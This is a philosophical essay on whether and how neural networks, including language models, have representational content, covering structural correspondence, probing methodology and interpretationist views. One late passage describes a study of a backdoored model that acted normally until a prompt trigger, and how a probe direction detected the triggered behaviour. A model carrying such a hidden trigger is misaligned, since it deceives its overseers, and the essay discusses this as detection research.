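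A rat's hippocampus contains *place cells*, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. This correlation is useful even without any relation between the cells. For example, a rat could learn to pull a lever whenever the cell for the top-right corner fires. The cells don't form a map in the tissue, since their physical arrangement doesn't match the arrangement of the places.

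The important relation is *co-activation*, the tendency of cells for nearby places to activate one another. These links could develop as the rat explores, because it passes through neighbouring places one after another. When the rat rests or sleeps, the cells fire in sequences that its current position doesn't cause. Some sequences follow routes the rat has taken before. Others occur just before it moves and lead to a place where it has found food or seen someone put food.

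The evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. In Shea's simplified version, the brain runs through several sequences that end at the food, and the rat follows the shortest. Suppose one sequence reaches the food in three steps and another in five. Choosing the three-step sequence gives the rat a short walk only because each step between cells corresponds to a short distance on the ground. If co-activation linked cells for distant places, the shortest sequence might be a very long walk. (Most models of the process have activity spread through the whole array at once instead of trying the routes in turn, but they rely on the same correspondence.)

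Reaching the food is one of the rat's task functions, and the correspondence helps explain how the rat succeeds. On Shea's theory, co-activation therefore has its own content. When one cell activates another, the co-activation represents that the two places are near each other.

### When a correspondence gives content

Shea calls a structural correspondence *exploitable* if it meets two conditions:

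1. Processing in the system is systematically sensitive to the relation $V$ between the vehicles.
2. The relation $H$, and the things it relates, matter to the system given its task functions.

Processing is systematically sensitive to a relation if it treats the relation the same way wherever it occurs, as the rat's brain does if it treats any co-activation as one step of a route. The relation must also exist independently of how later processing responds to the vehicles. Otherwise a look-up table that stored a separate response to each symbol would qualify, since we could always define a relation between symbols by comparing the responses.

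An exploitable correspondence becomes an *unmediated explanatory structural correspondence* if it plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions by carrying out an algorithm. Such a correspondence is sufficient for content, so $V$ holding between two vehicles represents that $H$ holds between the corresponding things.

The mug and the coin fail the first condition, because nothing on the desk responds to our list of pairs. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses Shea's example of a correspondence inside a brain that fails the same condition. Neurons might differ slightly in hue, and some mapping would make their hues mirror a relation between things in the animal's surroundings. But no process in the brain takes a difference in hue as its input, so the hues represent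 nothing.

The word "unmediated" excludes the same kind of case here as it did with the toy, whose components didn't represent brightness. The match with distance can be approximate, because a rat whose cells roughly mirror distances will choose roughly the shortest routes, and this is the success that needs explaining.

Honeybee dances are a harder case. They vary systematically with the direction of the nectar, so relations between dances mirror relations between directions. But a bee following one dance doesn't compare it with another. Shea concludes that each dance has content because of what it correlates with, but that the relations between dances don't represent anything. A structural representation needs parts that the system uses together in one episode of behaviour. These parts can occur one after another, as when a rat's place cells fire in sequence while it plans.

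When Llama-2 processes "Paris" alone, the distance between its activations for Paris and those it would have had for Rome may have no more effect than one bee's dance has on another's. Asking the model which of two cities is further north is a better test for a map, because both names are in the prompt and the model could compare the activations they produce.

Some critics argue that even simple detectors count as structural representations. *Understanding Structural Representations* (Artiga, 2026) discusses a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on when a bat's ultrasound is present. The "on" state has a higher firing rate than the "off" state, and ultrasound has a higher frequency than background noise, so the relation between the states mirrors the relation between the sounds. Artiga replies that the cricket uses the two states but not the relation between them. If the ratio between the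 firing rates doubled but each state still occurred at the right times, the cricket would escape just as often.

Artiga is less confident that a stricter definition identifies an especially important kind of representation, because the explanation may come from the extra conditions rather than the structural correspondence. This is a bigger problem for people who think structural representations are the clearest cases of representation than for Shea, who offers structural correspondence as only one of several ways to have content.

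*The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) adds two requirements to Shea's. The system must be able to use the structure when the thing it mirrors isn't driving it, and to detect when the structure and that thing don't match. A rat that revises its map after a failed trip meets both requirements. A trained network with fixed weights might meet Shea's conditions but be unable to detect a mismatch.

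### Is this just another correlation?

When two place cells activate each other, their places are more likely to be close together, so co-activation carries correlational information about nearness. Shea agrees that most useful structural correspondences also carry such information, but he gives several reasons to treat the two as distinct rather than explain representation by correlation alone.

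A system can exploit a relation between two vehicles without using it to represent a relation between the things the vehicles represent. For example, one signal in the brain might represent the angle of the left eye and another the angle of the right. The difference between the signals correlates with the distance to the object in view, and the brain can use it to guide a reach. The difference represents that distance, not a relation between the eyes.

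A structure can also give content to a vehicle that has no useful correlations yet. If a new place cell joined the network of co-activation before it had responded to any place, its links to other cells would determine which place it represented. Similarly, an unlabelled dot on a paper map stands for a particular spot because of where it lies among the other dots.

Finally, a correspondence could arise by accident. Groups of neurons can settle spontaneously into repeating cycles. A cycle with ten stages might happen to match ten stages in the life of a plant, and an animal could use it to work out the time between two stages. The cycle would carry no information about the plant, because nothing about the plant affected how the cycle formed.

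The last case shows that the two relations are different in principle, but it probably matters little for trained networks, since training on data normally creates correlations along with any structure. The new place cell is more relevant, because if a language model calculates with the relations between its states for places, a state for an unfamiliar town could get its content from its position among the others.

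### Two tests for a language model

Williams applies this part of Shea's theory to language models and divides the question of whether a model exploits a correspondence into two.

*Causal sensitivity* means that later processing responds to the relation between the model's states. Changing one state and getting a different answer doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the state affects the answer.

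Williams finds more suggestive evidence in a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick of how models answer questions about capital cities. They found that certain layers add a particular vector (a list of numbers) to the activations. When the question is about Poland, this step changes the model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it often pushed the model towards the right capital, such as "Beijing" for China or "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and in many others it made the right capital more likely without changing the answer.

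Williams suggests, as a speculative extension of this finding, that a model given France and Paris as an example might calculate the offset between their activations and apply it to Poland:

$$a_{\text{Poland}} + (a_{\text{Paris}} - a_{\text{France}}) \approx a_{\text{Warsaw}}$$

If so, the model would be sensitive to a relation between states. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a model could add a vector it had learned for capitals without comparing France with Paris.

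*Success relevance* means that the model's success depends on how well its internal relation matches the relation in the world. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used those distances, the match with the asteroids wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

The usual alternative is that a language model's internal structures correspond to the statistics of text rather than to the world. A structure that mirrors which cities are capitals will also tend to mirror which city and country names occur together. Williams proposes rearranging a layer's activations to fit the structure of the world better, then rearranging them to fit the statistics of text better, and comparing the effects on performance. This can work only where the two structures differ. For example, writers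 may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, or Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. If the model performs better when the arrangement fits the real capitals, that is evidence that it exploits a correspondence with the world.

The result also depends on what counts as doing better, since predicting likely text and giving true answers are different tasks. An earlier experiment that shifted activations towards or away from the right coordinates for cities included no comparison with word statistics, so it couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

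### Churchland's maps of similarity

The philosopher Paul Churchland described the activation spaces of neural networks as maps decades before large language models existed. Matthew Brown summarises this view, known as *state-space semantics*, in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). For example, in a network that has learned to classify faces as male or female, typical male faces produce activations in one region of the space, typical female faces in another, and ambiguous faces near the border. For Churchland, the space is a map of how faces resemble and differ from each other, and the regions are the network's concepts.

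Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this makes it hard to say when two networks share a concept. If a concept is a region in a particular space, and one network's space has 20 dimensions while another's has 50, it is not obvious how a region of the first could be the same as a region of the second. Laakso and Cottrell responded in *How Can I Know What You Think?* by comparing the distances between activations instead of the dimensions. They checked whether inputs that were close together in one network were also close together in the other. Networks that learned the same categories from differently encoded inputs had similar patterns of distances.

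This helps to say when two networks are alike, but not what their states are about. Artiga notes that defenders of examples like Churchland's still have to show that the networks use the relations between their states. The face network might not, because it classifies each face separately by which side of a border its activations fall on, so it may never compare two faces. If it never does, then on Shea's theory its states could still represent features of faces by correlating with them, but the distances between those states would represent nothing.

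A network whose task was to judge how alike two faces are would be a better candidate. Shea discusses evidence that people differ in which objects they judge to be similar, and that these differences match differences in how close together the objects' activity patterns are in each person's brain. People therefore probably rely on those distances when they judge similarity. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), neuroscientists who study such patterns, likewise hold that representation requires later neurons to use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour.

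### Do different models converge on the world?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) revived the comparison of activation spaces. It proposed that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike, even when one model is trained on images and another on text, because the representations all approximate the structure of the same underlying reality. Huh and colleagues use "representation" to mean a model's internal encoding of its inputs, which needn't be correct or incorrect about anything.

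One way to test this is to give an image model a set of pictures and a language model the matching captions. For each item, researchers find the $k$ closest other items in each model's activation space and calculate what share of these neighbours the two models have in common. If seven of the ten nearest neighbours are the same in both, the score for that item is 0.7. For two unrelated models and $n$ items, the expected score is only

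$$\frac{k}{n-1}$$

which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand items. Measures that compare the whole arrangement at once are less reliable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that these scores rise by chance when models have more units per layer. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours models with more layers.

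Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures and counting only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. The convergence in whole arrangements then largely disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across models, but the distances between neighbours were not similar. However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over layers can itself remove the trend, so it remains open whether whole arrangements converge.

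Similarity can also come from the design of the models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, across a range of model sizes, language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a measure of overall similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so a high score is poor evidence that models share a picture of it. Similar design doesn't explain away the agreement about neighbours between image and text models, which often have different designs and always have different inputs.

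Newman's point applies here too. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that convergence can become almost trivial if researchers allow too many ways of matching one model's activations to another's. For instance, if a layer has 4,096 units and the test uses 1,000 inputs, a linear formula can usually turn the first model's activations into any other set of activations, so finding one would show nothing about either model.

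Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that alignment between models can't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose two models both group Sydney with the world's capitals. They might both represent Sydney as a capital and be wrong, represent it as a famous city and be right, or track only how people use the word. The models could agree perfectly in all three cases, so their agreement doesn't show what they represent or whether it exists in the real world.

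A defender of the hypothesis could reply that models trained on such different data would be unlikely to agree unless something in the world had shaped both. This is a reasonable argument for a common cause, although the cause could partly be people's habits in choosing what to photograph and write about. If the cause is the world, the models have a relation to it that they could exploit, but their agreement doesn't show that they do.

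Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying what activations do in particular tasks. They say Shea emphasizes the consumers of representations. His theory doesn't need that emphasis, but testing his conditions would require much the same experiments as the ones they recommend. Both of Williams's tests concern a single network and its tasks, so resembling other networks is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing them.

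## The view that decodable information is enough

To apply Shea's conditions to a network, a researcher has to know what the network's tasks are and how it performs them. Machine learning researchers commonly use a weaker standard that doesn't require this knowledge, under which a state represents whatever a probe can decode from it. This standard makes claims about representation easy to test, and it is enough for a lot of useful research.

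### Information, usability and use

Baker and colleagues distinguish four properties an internal state can have. It can *carry information* about something. The information can be *useful*, meaning relevant to the system's goals. It can be in a *usable format*, meaning that later processing could extract it. And the system can *actually use* it, meaning that the state affects what the system does next. A state can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a rat's brain might carry information about the texture of a maze's walls in a usable format, even though texture doesn't matter for finding the cheese. The same information becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out.

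Baker and colleagues use these properties to sort research into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about. Level 2 also requires the information to be useful, in a usable format, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. They don't consider the higher levels more correct, because each level suits different research. In an informal poll they held at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some researchers said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, but none said the reverse.

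Level 1 needs no theory of content, because carrying information is a statistical relation that researchers can measure without deciding what the network is for. Every layer of a network represents the input, since its activations depend on the input. Researchers can then ask which representations are better. An ideal representation for telling cats from dogs in photos would keep everything that bears on the answer and discard everything else, such as the colour of the carpet. Researchers can study how close a layer comes to this ideal without deciding whether the layer is about cats.

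### How probing works

Suppose we want to use a probe to find out whether a language model's activations distinguish parts of speech. This isn't just a matter of recognising words, since "love" is a verb in "I love Paris" and a noun in "love is blind". The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled each word with its part of speech.
2. Run the model on the sentences, keeping its weights fixed, and save one layer's activations at each word.
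3. Train a classifier to predict the labels from the activations.
4. Test the classifier on sentences that were not in its training set.
5. Repeat the process for the other layers.

The classifier is usually linear. It gives each label $k$ a score

$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w_k$ is a list of weights and $b_k$ is a constant, and it chooses the label with the highest score. For a numerical property such as latitude, researchers use linear regression instead, as Gurnee and Tegmark did.

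The test items must differ enough from the training items. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for instance, trains a probe to pick out one of nine sentences. In one experiment, it keeps all trials based on the same passage in either the training set or the test set, so no test passage appears in the probe's training set.

Comparing probe scores across layers shows where a property is easiest to read. In BERT, an early transformer, probes for part of speech do best in the middle layers. A low score is harder to interpret. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) and other papers note that researchers have often taken low scores to mean that the information is absent, when it may be present in a form that the probe can't read.

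### Why researchers prefer linear probes

A linear probe and a unit in a network both start by computing a weighted sum of the activations they receive. If a linear probe can read a property from a layer, a single unit in the next layer could in principle read it too, so researchers treat linear decodability as a sign that information is in a usable format.

The signals that leave the eye, for example, carry information about whether the object in view is a cat, but not in this format. The brain has to process them much further before a weighted sum can give the answer.

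To see what such processing does in a smaller case, suppose a layer has two units, each with an activation of 0 or 1, and a property holds when exactly one activation is 1.

| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

The two activations settle the answer completely, but no weighted sum with a cut-off separates the yeses from the noes. Now suppose the next layer keeps both values and adds a third unit, $a_3 = a_1a_2$, which is 1 only when both of the others are. Then

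$$a_1 + a_2 - 2a_3$$

equals 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't. The third unit adds no information, since its value follows from the other two, but it makes the property linearly decodable. At Level 1, the extra layer achieves nothing, because processing can only preserve information or lose it. At Level 2, we can say what the layer is for.

Linear decodability is still only a proxy for usability, because a format's usability depends on the system reading it. Baker and colleagues point out that a person's visual system extracts information about cats from the signals leaving the eye, so in one sense the format is usable for that person. An encrypted file is likewise usable for someone who has the key.

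### When the probe does the work

A powerful probe can succeed by learning the task itself. Suppose a layer has one unit, which gives each word an arbitrary number: 1 for "eat", 2 for "apple", 3 for "sing" and 4 for "river". A linear probe can only choose a cut-off and label everything on one side a verb, so it gets at most three of the four words right. A small neural network probe can learn that 1 and 3 are verbs and 2 and 4 are nouns, and it will then label these four words correctly even in new sentences. But the layer doesn't group the verbs together, and the probe learned which words are verbs from the labels.

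To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on meaningless labels as well as real ones. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and applied it to every occurrence of the word. "Walk" might count as a preposition throughout, for example. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising one for each word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as

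$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

They tested probes on the first layer above the word-input layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with these results in percentages:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

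The three probes score almost the same on the real labels. But the large neural network could memorise nearly any labelling, so its score of 97.3 per cent is poor evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by part of speech.

Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on this layer of ELMo than on the next one up (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the lower layer, which helps a probe memorise labels.

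A probe's score on random labels therefore depends partly on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where this makes selectivity misleading. A probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, although the other tests suggested the opposite. Belinkov adds that random labels suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply the method to whole sentences.

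For geography, researchers can shuffle the true answers among the places. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times and compares the average error with the error on the true answers:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on true answers}}{\text{error on shuffled answers}}$$

If a probe's average error is 500 km with the true coordinates and 2,000 km with shuffled ones, the error reduction is 0.75. A probe that does no better with the true coordinates than with shuffled ones has an error reduction of 0.

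### How much information is in an activation?

Some defenders of the liberal view think there is nothing to fix. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that a probe's purpose is to estimate *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $T$ is the property, $R$ is the activations, $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. If half of a set of towns are in the northern hemisphere, the uncertainty about a town's hemisphere is one bit. The activations carry one bit of information about the hemisphere if they always reveal it, and none if they leave the uncertainty unchanged.

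An imperfect probe underestimates the information in the activations because it leaves more uncertainty than necessary. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the answer. In the four-word example, each number determines the part of speech, and the linear probe misses some of this information.

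This is consistent, but it has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues prove and accept. A model computes its activations from a sentence, so they can't contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, as is almost certain, the activations don't contain less either, so BERT's processing leaves the amount of information unchanged. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that probing for linguistic properties may therefore not be well founded, and that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

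In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong measure. An encrypted document and its plain text have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but the plain text is much more useful. They count only the information that a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. On this measure, processing can create usable information, as the third unit did. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) offer another measure, of what a learner could extract from a limited number of examples. Both measures move from Level 1 to Level 2, and I think the encryption example shows why the move is necessary. Without it, a claim that a network represents something would add nothing to what we could learn from the network's input.

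*Conditional probing* also addresses a problem with baselines. Researchers often compare a layer with a simpler source of information, such as word identity, by subtracting one probe's score from the other's. Suppose word identity determines the part of speech in 90 cases out of 100, while a layer carries information only about the other 10. A probe on the layer alone might get 40 cases right, so the layer would look 50 points worse than the baseline even though it has the information the baseline lacks.

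Hewitt and colleagues instead train one probe on the baseline $B$ and another on the baseline together with the layer's activations $R$:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(B, R) - \text{score}(B)$$

In the example, the gain is $100 - 90 = 10$ points. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the ordinary comparison suggested that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that faded was already available in the input layer, while the information the model added from context lasted much deeper into the network.

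### Current practice

Probes can succeed even on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper compares trained networks with 100 copies with random weights. If no copy scores as well as the trained network, the estimated probability that a random network would score that high is at most 1 in 101.

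Probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat random guessing at judging whether film reviews are positive, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. Much of the information comes from the identity of the words and survives random processing, so the other layers can still contain it. But beating random guessing is poor evidence that training put it there.

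The same study tested place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model, by randomising every layer above the input. A probe on the input layer accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates. At the last randomised layer the figure was about 38 per cent, and it was higher at the last layer of the trained model. Training had therefore added some geographical structure to the later layers, but much of what a probe finds there was already available in the input layer.

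Other recent studies design controls for specific shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

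*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses three controls: shuffled labels, a random compression of the activations to 64 numbers, and a classifier that uses only the words in the text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has already seen a test's questions, requires a comparison with the best classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

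*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends control tasks, simple probes, comparisons across layers, and repeated runs with different random starts and data splits. It accepts probing as a way to show that information is present, but requires an intervention to show that the model uses it.

### What a successful probe leaves open

These controls guard against finding information that isn't there or that training didn't produce, but they don't help choose among the many things a state does carry information about. Places far from the equator tend to be colder, so activations that carry information about latitude will probably also carry information about average temperature, and probes for both would easily beat shuffled labels. Conditional probing might show that the activations carry information about latitude beyond what temperature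 provides. But it might also show that they carry information about temperature beyond what latitude provides, and then both would remain candidates for what the activations represent.

A probe's success doesn't even show that a system encodes a property in the researcher's terms. The number five is written as 5 in decimal and 101 in binary. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decodes binary representations of numbers from their decimal features, because the two notations are systematically related. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the name "decoder's dictum" for the idea that brain activity represents whatever scientists can decode from it. In *Decoding the Brain*, they argue that the dictum is false.

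This view also lacks a distinction between an error and a weaker correlation. Suppose Gurnee and Tegmark's formula puts a town three degrees too far north. The formula might fit badly, the activations might carry only rough information about the town, or the network might represent the town in the wrong place. All three lower the probe's score in the same way.

A researcher at Level 2 can add a standard of correctness by assuming a task. For example, people often see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responds identically to faces and outlets, and we assume its task is to recognise people, then its response to an outlet is a mistake. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 provides no way to decide which task to assume.

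Defenders of the liberal view can reply that many research questions need neither a single content nor a standard of error. Engineers who fine-tune a model for a new job need it to contain the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original model used that information. If a probe can read users' medical conditions from a model's activations, that is a privacy problem whatever the activations are about. A stricter standard can also exclude states that matter. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase without understanding it can't yet use it to reply to anyone, but the memory may help them learn the language later.

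Barez and colleagues give the example of a 2024 AI safety experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in its prompt. The researchers took the model's average activations when it answered "yes" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average when it answered "no". The resulting direction separated triggered from ordinary behaviour almost perfectly, although the researchers had used no triggered examples to find it. That may be enough if the goal is only to detect triggered behaviour.

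The reply is right about many of these uses, but an alarm also has to work in conditions its designers haven't tested. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that the detector worked because triggered and ordinary activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the direction tracks danger. If another model's triggered and ordinary activations were closer together, the detector might work only if its direction tracked the right correlate.

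## The view that representation depends on the interpreter

Llama-2's activations probably carry information about both latitude and temperature. To decide which one they represent, Shea would ask which correlation explains how the network performs its tasks. Some philosophers doubt that facts about the network alone determine the answer. On their view, researchers choose the description that suits what they want to explain, and two researchers can choose differently without either being wrong about the network.

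### Real mechanisms, useful descriptions

The philosopher Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, defends a detailed version of this view. Her first example is a physical system that adds. Suppose that states $s_1$ and $s_2$ together cause state $s_3$, and that an interpretation $f$ assigns a number to each state. The system adds if the numbers always fit:

$$f(s_1) + f(s_2) = f(s_3)$$

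For example, the states we label 2 and 3 should cause the state we label 5. The states cause one another whether or not anyone labels them.

Egan applies the same division to the brain. An early stage of vision computes how sharply light intensity changes at each point of an image. A full theory of this stage includes the mathematical function, the mechanism that computes it, and facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as that sharp changes in light usually come from the edges of objects. Egan argues that this is enough to explain why the animal usually finds edges. Saying that a state *represents* an edge adds what she calls an intentional gloss, an informal description that connects the theory to the ability we wanted to explain. As Egan explains in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, the gloss also lets us sort the mechanism's runs into accurate and mistaken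 ones, but a state is accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss.

The dispute over what the frog's cells represent shows why someone might believe that representation depends on the interpreter. Egan thinks philosophers can't settle it because the rival answers serve different explanations. We should say *fly* when explaining how the frog fits into its environment, but *small dark moving thing* may be better when explaining how its visual mechanisms work. In her view, a theorist who says that one answer is correct because it gives the better explanation is already relying on the theorist's interests.

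Egan considers the brain states themselves, the vehicles of representation, to be as real as genes. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026) therefore describes her view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. The view also applies easily to neural networks. If patterns of activation help cause a network's behaviour and researchers assign contents to them in a suitable gloss, the researchers' model has representations.

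The philosopher William Bechtel objects that neuroscientists who study place cells are trying to find out what the cells represent. Egan replies that they have found out which conditions make the cells fire and how the firing guides the rat, and that once they know this, there is nothing more to discover about content. She would presumably say the same about Llama-2 if researchers worked out how its activations correlate with latitude and how later layers use them.

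A harder objection is that scientists may be unable to find the vehicles without assigning contents first. Gurnee and Tegmark, for instance, found their two directions by starting with latitude and longitude. Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that vehicles and contents are so closely connected that content can't be left outside the theory. Shagrir raises a related problem in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*. If content helps to determine which computation a system performs, and content is a gloss, then the computation is partly a gloss too.

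Egan accepts that content can guide the search for mechanisms, but she treats it as a placeholder for an unfinished theory. This reply seems right about the latitude direction. Once researchers have found it, they can write it down as a list of weights and test whether later layers respond to it, without mentioning latitude. But the reply depends on the tests distinguishing that direction from its neighbours. If they don't, researchers still rely partly on the label to pick it out.

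### A job that only a representation could do

William Ramsey thinks researchers call many things representations that aren't, though he doesn't think content depends on the interpreter. In 2007 he argued that a state should count as a representation only if it works enough like a familiar kind of representation, such as a map or a sentence.

Mere detectors fail this test, and so does the rifle's firing pin, an example Shea took from Ramsey. Ramsey called such things "mere causal relays" and thought the internal states in many neural network models were relays too. Ten years later he complained that researchers counted almost anything between a network's input and its output as a representation. He wrote that the representational theory of mind was becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind".

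An internal map can pass the test. Ramsey describes a toy car that gets through an S-shaped tunnel because its rudder follows a groove of the same shape inside the car. He counts the groove as a representation of the tunnel. François Tonneau objects that by that standard a key would represent its lock, and Egan notes that the car can't get through any other tunnel.

Egan also rejects part of the test. She argues that any successful explanation of representation in simpler terms will describe something that looks like causal relays. Biochemistry similarly explains life without mentioning a vital force, and nobody concludes that it has failed.

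Ramsey's demand is still a useful check on claims about networks. Suppose one word in the prompt activates a unit whose only effect is to make another word more likely. A probe could decode the first word from the unit perfectly, but calling the unit a representation would add nothing to the causal explanation. Shea agrees about the firing pin but allows some detectors to have content. He and Ramsey could therefore disagree about whether a latitude state is a representation if the network uses it without comparing it with other states as part of a map.

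### Does behaviour have to succeed?

Shea answers Ramsey by arguing that correct representations explain how a system succeeds at its tasks, and that relays don't explain this. Robert Rupert (2021), in *Content without Function*, doubts that cognitive scientists are trying to explain success at all.

In Rupert's view, cognitive scientists explain departures from a *null hypothesis*, the prediction that two things are unrelated. In a reading test, for example, the null hypothesis is that what people write when asked about a text doesn't correlate with the text itself. For people who know the language, the two do correlate, and the scientist's job is to model the processes responsible. A parent may care whether a child passed the test, but the scientist's explanation doesn't depend on that.

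Other behaviour is even harder to describe as success or failure. After seeing the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it, people are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. Someone may throw a broken can-opener across the room in frustration. Rupert expects representations to feature in explanations of many such cases.

He suggests treating the possible sources of content as variables in a statistical model. One variable could be how strongly activity in part of a person's brain has correlated with Pat's presence in the past. Researchers could measure how much this correlation explains whether the person greets Pat today. Learning, evolution and past causal contact could each account for some of the variation. This approach would suit base language models, since we can measure how their outputs differ from chance without first deciding what counts as success for them.

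In a published reply, Shea says that Rupert has moved to a wider question. Rupert lists the behaviour that cognitive science explains, whereas Shea asks which behaviour counts as the kind of success that correct representation explains. Calling behaviour successful doesn't imply approval, since stabbing someone in the heart can be successful behaviour. Shea adds that delusions fit his theory well, because people's mistaken representations help explain why their lives go badly. Priming, as in the "lamp" example, depends on properties of the vehicles rather than their contents.

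The strongest part of Shea's reply is that scientists of every kind study how variables go together, so Rupert's method doesn't show what is special about representation. We could use a statistical model to measure how well a state's past correlation with latitude predicts Llama-2's answers, but we would need something more to say when the state misrepresented latitude. Rupert's examples still show that Shea's theory is incomplete. It is hard to say what task someone performs by doodling on a notebook, even if representations help to explain the doodle.

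### Is content as objective as causation?

Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, argues that Shea assumes that internal states really have contents without showing that they do. Her argument uses Aristotle's distinction between what a process is for and what sets it off. We understand why a bear eats a great deal in autumn when we learn that it will hibernate. But changes in temperature and light set off the eating, not a goal of hibernating.

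Salay says the same about a network that sorts photographs. Saying that it has learned what a dog is helps us make sense of a lot of arithmetic, but the pixels and the weights produce the answer. She doesn't think robustness changes this. Two networks with the same design might differ in robustness only because one trained on more varied photographs, and it would be strange if only that one had real contents. Salay accepts that people use representations, but she thinks it is a mistake to look for their contents inside the head.

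Shea's book contains an answer to much of this, which has four steps:

1. Content depends on which correlations causally explain how a system came to perform its tasks and performs them robustly. It doesn't depend on whether we find it handy to talk about content.
2. Whether one thing causally explains another is an objective matter. If it weren't, every science that gives causal explanations would have the same problem.
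3. Our interests affect only whether we bother to mention contents. Shea describes a thermostat that senses both sunlight and heat, and that controls both a radiator and an air vent. It may have representations, even though we would learn almost nothing by mentioning them.
4. Contents capture patterns that a description of internal causes misses. If we watched only the thumbs of a teenager playing a video game, the movements would look arbitrary. They make sense once we can see what is happening on the screen.

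In his reply to critics, Shea says that representations are "not posited, they are discovered". We can explain why there are more dark moths in a forest of dark trees by saying that birds eat the pale ones, and natural selection is taking place even if we never mention it.

This answers part of Salay's case. Shea doesn't need contents to cause anything. He compares them to the squareness of a peg, which explains why the peg won't fit into a round hole of the same area, even if the peg's material does the pushing. However, his fourth step shows only that contents add something to a list of internal causes. Salay points out other ways to describe a system without mentioning content, such as dynamical systems theory, which uses equations for how a system and its surroundings change together over time.

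The fourth step doesn't refute Egan either, because her theories already include correlations between internal states and distant things. She and Shea could agree about everything that happens between the teenager's thumbs and the screen. They disagree about step 2. In an exchange under her blog post, Egan said that explanatory relevance is partly pragmatic. A commenter replied that, in that case, interests also affect which correlations the theory includes, so she can't confine the role of interests to the gloss.

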